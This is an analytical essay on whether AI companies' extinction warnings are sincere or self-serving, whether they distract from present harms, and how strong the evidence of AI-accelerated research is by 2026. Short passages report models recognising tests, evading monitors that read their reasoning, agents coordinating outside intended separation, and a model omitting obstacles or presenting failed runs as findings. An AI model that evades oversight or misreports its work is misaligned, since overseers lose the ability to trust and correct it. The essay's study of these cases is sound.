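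Past promises are a better reason for doubt. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy which implied that it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how the company loosened that policy, and says that each change came at a higher valuation. Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, so any change would have come at a higher valuation than the last. But it is significant that the changes loosened the policy. After a revision in October 2024, the independent group SaferAI cut its rating of the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9.

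OpenAI's precautions have had similar limits. In 2026 it paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was so good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that outside testers then said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### Which version of the charge fits

Of the three versions of the charge, deliberate deception about the danger fits the record worst. Altman expressed the fear privately before he had anything to sell, and Anthropic played it down when addressing investors. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz takes this as proof that many of them are terrified. That may overstate what a signature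 shows, but it would be hard to get so many people to sign something they privately dismissed as marketing.

There is better evidence that companies mislead people about regulation. OpenAI called for regulation but opposed several specific rules, and Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its chief executive's essays would suggest. This is ordinary lobbying, and people who sincerely believe in a danger can do it too.

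The view that a company can sincerely believe its extinction warnings and also benefit from them fits Anthropic fairly well. Its warnings help it recruit, and it has accepted disadvantages that last weeks or months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

Selection is probably the best explanation for the industry as a whole. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Lifland, whose organisation has no AI models to sell, wants one as soon as possible. In their letter, the employees asked for the ability to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Selection would produce a letter like this, and it would also lead people who want to stop altogether to leave, as Coxon did.

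Several kinds of evidence could better distinguish the three explanations. If Public Citizen's suit goes ahead, a court might order the companies to hand over internal messages about when and why they issued warnings. Messages showing that a company timed a warning to raise its share price would support deception, while arguments among staff about how much safety work the company could take on would support sincere belief. Legislators could publish the draft bills that companies send them, for voters to compare with the companies' public essays. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they could confirm whether it keeps to its 14-day wait when a competitor is about to overtake it.

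Market selection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it needs a different test. Researchers could compare how much investors offer similar founders who do and don't promise to stop if governments or independent scientists tell them to. If those who promise raise much less, the market is filtering out people willing to act on the warning.

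## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Extinction warnings could do harm even if AI companies gain nothing from them. According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to existential risk reduces attention to the present harms of AI, such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring software. This could happen whatever the motives behind a warning, because even a sincere professor with no shares in AI companies can take up an hour that a legislator would have spent on face recognition. Crawford made this criticism in 2016, and it became common in the summer of 2023, after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

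Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between the public, governments and donors.

### The charge since 2023

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the machines* that such an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong. That is a fair objection to telling people to stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that people can talk about extinction without neglecting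 other problems.

Two months later Alex Hanna, of Gebru's research institute DAIR, and Emily Bender made the charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that get few headlines, such as wage theft through software that manages shift workers, and the trauma of contractors who label violent material so that chatbots can avoid it. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios. One of their examples was the set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden that summer, though these also included research on bias and privacy. Hanna and Bender show that the harms are real and that executives talk about extinction, but not that the harms would have received more attention if the executives had kept quiet. Bender repeated the charge in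 May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

In a 2023 essay for Noema, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers suggested that one alarming idea can absorb a whole society's attention, because people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what matters. But the limit on attention doesn't determine what the idea will displace. Worry about extinction might displace worry about biased software, worry about pandemics, or interest in something less important, such as football. It might also get people interested in AI who then learn about biased software.

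AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, published a more careful version of this argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object that, under longtermist arithmetic, trillions of future lives can outweigh any present injustice. They write that "one framework is designed to override the other".

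Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short causal chains, which are easier to model. As a counterexample, they describe a longer chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and it gives longtermists a good reason, by their own standards, to care about rights. However, the wider argument applies only to people who follow the longtermist arithmetic, and many people fear extinction for other reasons.

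### The argument in four steps

Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument so that they could test each part. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
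- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today if it has these effects. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". They find no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment, and they point out that executives in other industries have had a big say in policy without it. Companies also respond to present harms when these threaten their brands. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

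Some of this evidence is weak. Google acted quickly because the pictures embarrassed it publicly, but no company is embarrassed that way when a faulty program costs a warehouse worker an hour's pay. Critics also don't need to show all four effects, since any one could be enough to distract people. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the training data, which could do nothing to prevent extinction.

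One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which would look bad if its campaigns hurt the victims of biased software. This is a reason to check the paper's examples, which anyone can do, and to keep in mind that its authors chose them.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

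They divided the participants into four groups. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with a few lines of text, and the fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

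Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. By the last study, they rated whether AI is capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dash means the paper reports no result.

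| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

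The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the first study, they even made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause such harms, perhaps because bad news about one aspect of AI makes people think worse of the others.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 does fit the hypothesis. Participants who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because biased software looks trivial next to the end of the world. Taken alone, the result would easily count as statistically significant. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and some striking results will appear by chance when researchers run that many tests. They therefore adjusted the P value, which measures how likely a difference at least that large would be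 if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

A cut-off shouldn't decide the matter when the result is that close, so the repeat, Study 3, is more informative. It had 1,800 more participants than Study 2, and each participant rated every kind of outcome rather than only one. It found no fall at all. The most likely explanation is that the result in Study 2 was a fluke. But half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so if the fall happened mainly among the Britons, Study 3 could not have found it.

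In every group of the last study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. That fits polls from late 2025, in which Americans still worried far more about jobs than about a rogue AI after more than two years of prominent warnings. The distraction hypothesis is probably wrong about public opinion. But these studies could have missed a small effect, or one that builds up over years, since participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight afterwards. The participants who read nothing had also lived through a year of news about extinction before the first study began.

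The experiments don't show much about institutions, however. A person filling in a rating scale can be very worried about everything, but a committee has time for only so many hearings, and research budgets, front pages and careers are limited too. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

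### What newspapers cover

Extinction takes up a fairly small part of news coverage of problems with AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

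| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. But critics can point to the last row, which shows that existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as all of AI's environmental harm, even though data centres already use a great deal of electricity and water.

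The percentages are approximate. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and in a sample they checked, the model had put about 15% of the items in a plainly wrong category. A share of coverage also can't show what newspapers would have covered otherwise. Testing that would require comparing how often they wrote about, for example, wrongful arrests before and after the spring of 2023.

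A count of articles also gives little information about whose harms they describe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, found that right-wing American outlets devoted a larger share of their articles to discrimination and toxic content than left-wing outlets did (36% against 25%). Many of the right-wing articles complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives. The left-wing coverage included the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after face recognition wrongly linked her to a carjacking.

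Ordinary business news probably takes more coverage away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research on how journalists cover AI and finds the coverage mostly positive and led by the industry. In a 2018 study of British outlets, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Much of this research predates ChatGPT, and Nielsen acknowledges that some reporters put extinction first. But if newspapers neglected the victims of biased software when hardly anybody was writing about extinction, talk of extinction can't be the main reason for that neglect.

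### What governments did

Senators spent a modest share of their AI forums on extinction in the autumn of 2023. After the meeting where Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), he held eight more forums, covering subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. Loi and colleagues worry more about who prepared the senators. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, paid for a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the forums. The safety movement therefore had access, but if it used that access to keep other subjects off the agenda, the list of forums suggests that it mostly failed.

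President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered both kinds of risk. Its reporting duties for very large models got most of the attention, but it had sections on workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights. It directed the Justice Department to report on the use of AI in policing, bail and sentencing, and the health department to plan for how states use algorithms to decide who gets public benefits. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, thinks talk of extinction diverts resources, but she called the order comprehensive. O'Sullivan is right that it was stricter about future models, since much of the civil rights section only called for agencies to write reports and guidance.

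President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both halves of it. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, singling out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Trump calls the fear of extinction a hoax, so that fear can hardly explain why he dislikes laws against discrimination. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, one of the few new federal laws about AI in these years, addresses a present harm. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them.

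The European Union's AI Act offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison, because the European Commission drafted it in April 2021, long before the alarm of 2023. The draft banned a few practices and listed a larger number of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, policing and deciding who receives benefits. Legislators then negotiated for more than two years and added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The protections against present harms also grew during that time, whereas we'd expect them to have shrunk or stood still if extinction had distracted legislators. The final Act added bans on building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet and on most uses of software that claims to read the emotions of workers and pupils. It also requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system might affect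 people's rights before they use it.

The AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and benefits, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. A critic could point out that the rules for the most capable models took effect on schedule while the Commission sought to delay those for hiring and benefits. But the Commission's stated reasons were that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies found the rules burdensome, and companies had been asking for relief from regulation long before anyone in Brussels worried about superintelligence.

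Britain offers the strongest evidence for the distraction hypothesis. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about harm to society. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to national governments. The comparison would be more convincing if the British government had funded work on present harms as generously at home. In February 2024 it gave its existing regulators, who deal with matters such as privacy and discrimination, £10 million to prepare for AI, a tenth of what it had promised the taskforce.

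The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose original plans included testing for bias and other effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. As critics had predicted, an official body had dropped a present harm to concentrate on more serious dangers, but the new name reflected a concern with national security and crime more than with extinction. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI for fraud and to make images of child sexual abuse, both of which are present harms. It is still interested in the risk of losing control of AI, and runs a fund for alignment research that has reached £27 million with its partners' contributions and has awarded its first 60 grants.

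In law, the hypothesis that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms fails for the United States and the European Union, where efforts to address those harms lost ground mainly to opponents of regulation. It is partly right about Britain, where the government built something impressive to address future risks but did much less about present ones.

### Who gets the money

Loi and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy's spending as evidence that resources are misdirected. In a sentence that begins "Since 2023", they write that it has directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment". They took the figure from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which Stephen McAleese posted on LessWrong in 2023 and updated in January 2025. McAleese gives it as the total for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017, an average of between $40 million and $50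 million a year. The total includes grants to organisations such as Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI rather than alignment. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023.

The funder's spending has risen so fast that correcting the figure doesn't save the other side's argument. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 alone, half of the disputed total. McAleese had estimated $63.6 million for the same year from public grants, which shows how much these sums depend on what people count. Funding from other donors is growing too. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before.

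Nobody has made an equally careful count of funding for work on present harms. McAleese deliberately left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The best-known organisations in AI ethics have far smaller budgets. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. Coalitions of foundations have promised much more. Ten foundations together announced over $200 million in November 2023, without a timetable. In October 2025 a group that includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, jobs and culture. That is about $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2024.

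The comparison makes AI ethics look less well funded than it is, because some of the money spent on it doesn't appear in lists of AI ethics grants. A university pays the salary of a law professor who studies discrimination by algorithms, and a civil rights group pays for a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest from its general budget. Universities also do a lot of work useful for AI safety, but specialist donors fund a much larger share of AI safety than of AI ethics.

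A gap in funding is also evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had given away about $2.8 billion, of which 12% went to AI safety and the rest to causes such as global health, farm animals and preventing pandemics. If its founders had never heard of superintelligence, they would probably have given more to those other causes rather than to AI ethics. The British government's £100 million is a more plausible case of distraction, because a ministry with money for AI could easily have given more of it to regulators.

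Grants to AI ethics show no sign of shrinking either. The Ford Foundation's 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about $0.11 million a year, and its 2023 grant about $0.44 million a year. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have partly decided on the second one before the alarm about extinction in 2023, but the much larger pledge of 2025 came afterward.

Research papers are divided far more evenly than donations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sorts papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and finds 2,874 on safety only, 2,959 on ethics only and 609 on both. Safety's real share is probably larger, because two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and the count leaves out the unreviewed papers that many safety researchers prefer. "Safety" here also includes work on making ordinary systems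 reliable, which has little to do with extinction. Even so, these counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of superintelligence has left little research on ethics.

The two groups rarely work together. About 83% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were between people in the same category. Safety and ethics together made up about 6% of the 102,329 papers at those conferences, so both seem to have a much larger rival in the rest of AI research. A young researcher who might have studied wrongful arrests is far more likely to have gone into making AI more capable than into preventing extinction.

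Fear of extinction appears to have left AI safety much better funded than AI ethics without reducing funding for AI ethics, except perhaps in Britain. Critics can still object that a few donors' fears decide which dangers get well-paid experts. That objection doesn't depend on the distraction hypothesis, and the donors could answer it by funding both fields.

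## Whether the danger is still speculation in 2026

Donors who favour AI safety over AI ethics would have a better case if the danger from superintelligence were well documented. Critics who make the epistemic charge say that it isn't, that people who fear extinction are speculating, and that the probabilities they give have no basis. The most detailed versions of this charge rely on evidence from 2025 or earlier, so we can now check them against another year of AI development.

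### What 81 papers took for granted

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked what academics assume when they write about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, and found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers not mainly about existential risk, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

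Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, often citing machines' victories at games such as chess. A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and Bareis and colleagues complain that these papers usually assume machines can have these qualities. According to one paper, AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Others switch from "AI" to "AGI" without defining either.

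These are real faults, but they matter less to the main argument for extinction risk, which doesn't need a conscious machine.

Probabilities were also very common in the papers. Bareis and colleagues report that one paper put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another estimated that building AI on language models could cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. They argue that such figures make guesses look like measurements and turn the people who make them into "experts". The complaint is fair, because nobody can know a figure like 0.05% with any precision. But a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because if it spends nothing on a danger, it is treating the probability as close to zero.

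Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence would hit bottlenecks because hardware is improving more slowly and research is becoming less productive. Another writer, Leggett, thought that capitalism already resembles a superintelligence, since it pursues a return on capital and manipulates people better than any person can.

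Bareis and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI is less a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise than a "wishful worry", a problem we would rather have than our actual ones. That conclusion goes well beyond their sample. They selected indexed papers mainly about existential risk, which left out most technical safety work. Researchers who find that an agent they trained has learned the wrong goal often publish online without peer review, and they need not mention extinction. The review is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems behave, though it is good evidence about how academics argue over extinction.

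The introduction also puts Marc Andreessen on the wrong side of the debate. It says that his ties to Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking, although Andreessen calls the fear of AI a cult. Bender and Hanna made much the same mistake. The introduction's error doesn't affect the reading of the 81 papers, but it weakens the paper's account of who benefits from the fear.

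### A sceptical paper after one year

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made claims that are easier to check in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025. He wrote that nobody had observed three things the extinction argument requires: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that developers can't correct.

El Louadi's evidence against self-improvement was weak even then. One of his graphs shows AI progressing smoothly, with no sudden acceleration. But he plotted how much AI should have improved, calculated from the growth in computing power with a standard formula, rather than measured performance. A line drawn that way can't show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

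A second graph shows annual spending on AI research rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while models' annual gains on an exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains were bound to shrink as models approached that limit.

El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 couldn't rule out a later acceleration. Within a year, outside researchers had reported one. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

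The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If we simply divide the extra speed in that proportion, Anthropic would have been progressing about twice as fast as before with AI's help, and about 1.2 times as fast without it.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the method. The table combines figures from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

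| Method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work | About 12 times |

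METR gave the last row very little weight. The figure came from quick Slack polls of staff, and employees feeling 12 times faster doesn't mean the company is. The other rows have problems too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at ordinary work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

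Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

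METR also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate its AI's power would be unlikely to do. This weakens the suspicion a critic might have that Anthropic arranged a flattering report two weeks before it sold shares to the public.

Anthropic had a different reason to prefer a low number, because its safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. When it released its Claude 5.2 models in November, it said they did not double the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Anthropic's own estimate was 1.88 times, and that 32 of its 100 repeat calculations gave 2 or more. A day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

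It also said that a lasting change in the rate of progress now fitted its data better than a single jump. El Louadi's claim that AI progress shows no inflection therefore now looks wrong, at least in Anthropic's case.

Some of the people who fear superintelligence also made forecasts that were too cautious. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. O'Sullivan's complaint that forecasts keep slipping doesn't apply to this forecast, which was too low.

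### Helping with research and replacing researchers

None of this is the intelligence explosion that Good described, in which machines design better machines without people. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the same conclusion from early results on a different test.

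El Louadi is therefore still right that nobody has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, but AI systems are closer to it than they were. In one internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on deciding what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude did at least as well as the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

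Thorstad's bottlenecks may still appear. METR saw no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

El Louadi called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts", but "narrow" is now a strange description of a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics does suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check every line of a proof, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and discard them. By contrast, a researcher deciding which experiment to run next may wait weeks to find out whether it was a good choice.

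### Strategic awareness and misalignment

El Louadi doesn't say what would count as strategic awareness. In a modest sense, a system would have it if it recognised its situation and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. Researchers have seen signs of this. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when people were testing it than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These results make good behaviour in a safety test less reassuring.

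Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated with one another around the time of the July break-in at Hugging Face. This makes it hard to maintain that AI systems show no strategic behaviour, or that they can't pursue an unauthorised plan for several days. But the agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody has shown that they had any aim that would outlast it, so the narrower claim that no AI has revealed a lasting ambition of its own still stands.

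Misalignment is harder to judge. El Louadi argued that chatbots' habit of flattering their users shows too much deference, the opposite of the cold pursuit of power that Bostrom fears. But flattery is also a small, fairly harmless case of training producing the wrong goal, because developers wanted honest answers and got a system that tells people what they like to hear.

He also wrote that developers had cut rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude, year after year. OpenAI's latest results are less encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because a model that recognises tests will do better on them than elsewhere. That could be true, but a pessimist could use the same argument to explain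 away almost any good result.

Nobody has observed misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct, so the third claim still holds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Waiting for proof of lethal, uncorrectable misalignment would be too dangerous, so smaller failures that developers repeatedly fail to fix would be more useful evidence.

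### What AI still does badly

The sceptics' best evidence comes from ordinary office work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of their own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failure, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest.

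One of the mistakes is especially relevant to self-improvement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A human researcher might make the same error, but one who made it regularly would not be trusted to run a laboratory alone.

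Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. This is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a research organisation, but it understates what AI can do. Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough at the first attempt. If testers remove each task that AI masters, it will fail the remaining ones however much it improves.

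In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues more broadly against the forecasts. A well-known METR chart shows how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. If the trend continues, AI will soon do work that takes people years. Naam compared such projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the projections imply. The gap widened between June and October 2026.

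Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks, while Naam looked at messy work in two other companies. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published enough. Together, their findings suggest that AI is improving very fast at work that a computer can grade, and more slowly at the rest. Predictions of superintelligence based on benchmark scores alone are therefore likely to be too early.

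The complaint that AGI is a vague target also stands. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, but the definition leaves out most actual jobs.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic, although METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. Nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic loss of control. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but OpenAI was able to let outsiders investigate it the following month.

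### How much evidence an extreme claim needs

In a passage quoted by Bareis and colleagues, Thorstad says that predictions of runaway machine intelligence are extraordinary claims and "should require correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He means growth that continues until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Nothing METR found comes close to proving that. It found that one company has gone about twice as fast for a year, with a wide margin of error.

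The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, thinks sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, treating many people for heart attacks they aren't having because sending home one person who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one.

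Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while engineers gave the physicist Richard Feynman estimates closer to 1 in 100.

Price suggests a much stricter limit for AI that might kill everyone, based on commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk we should accept.

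Even if the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 1,000 times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, which is still 500 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million.

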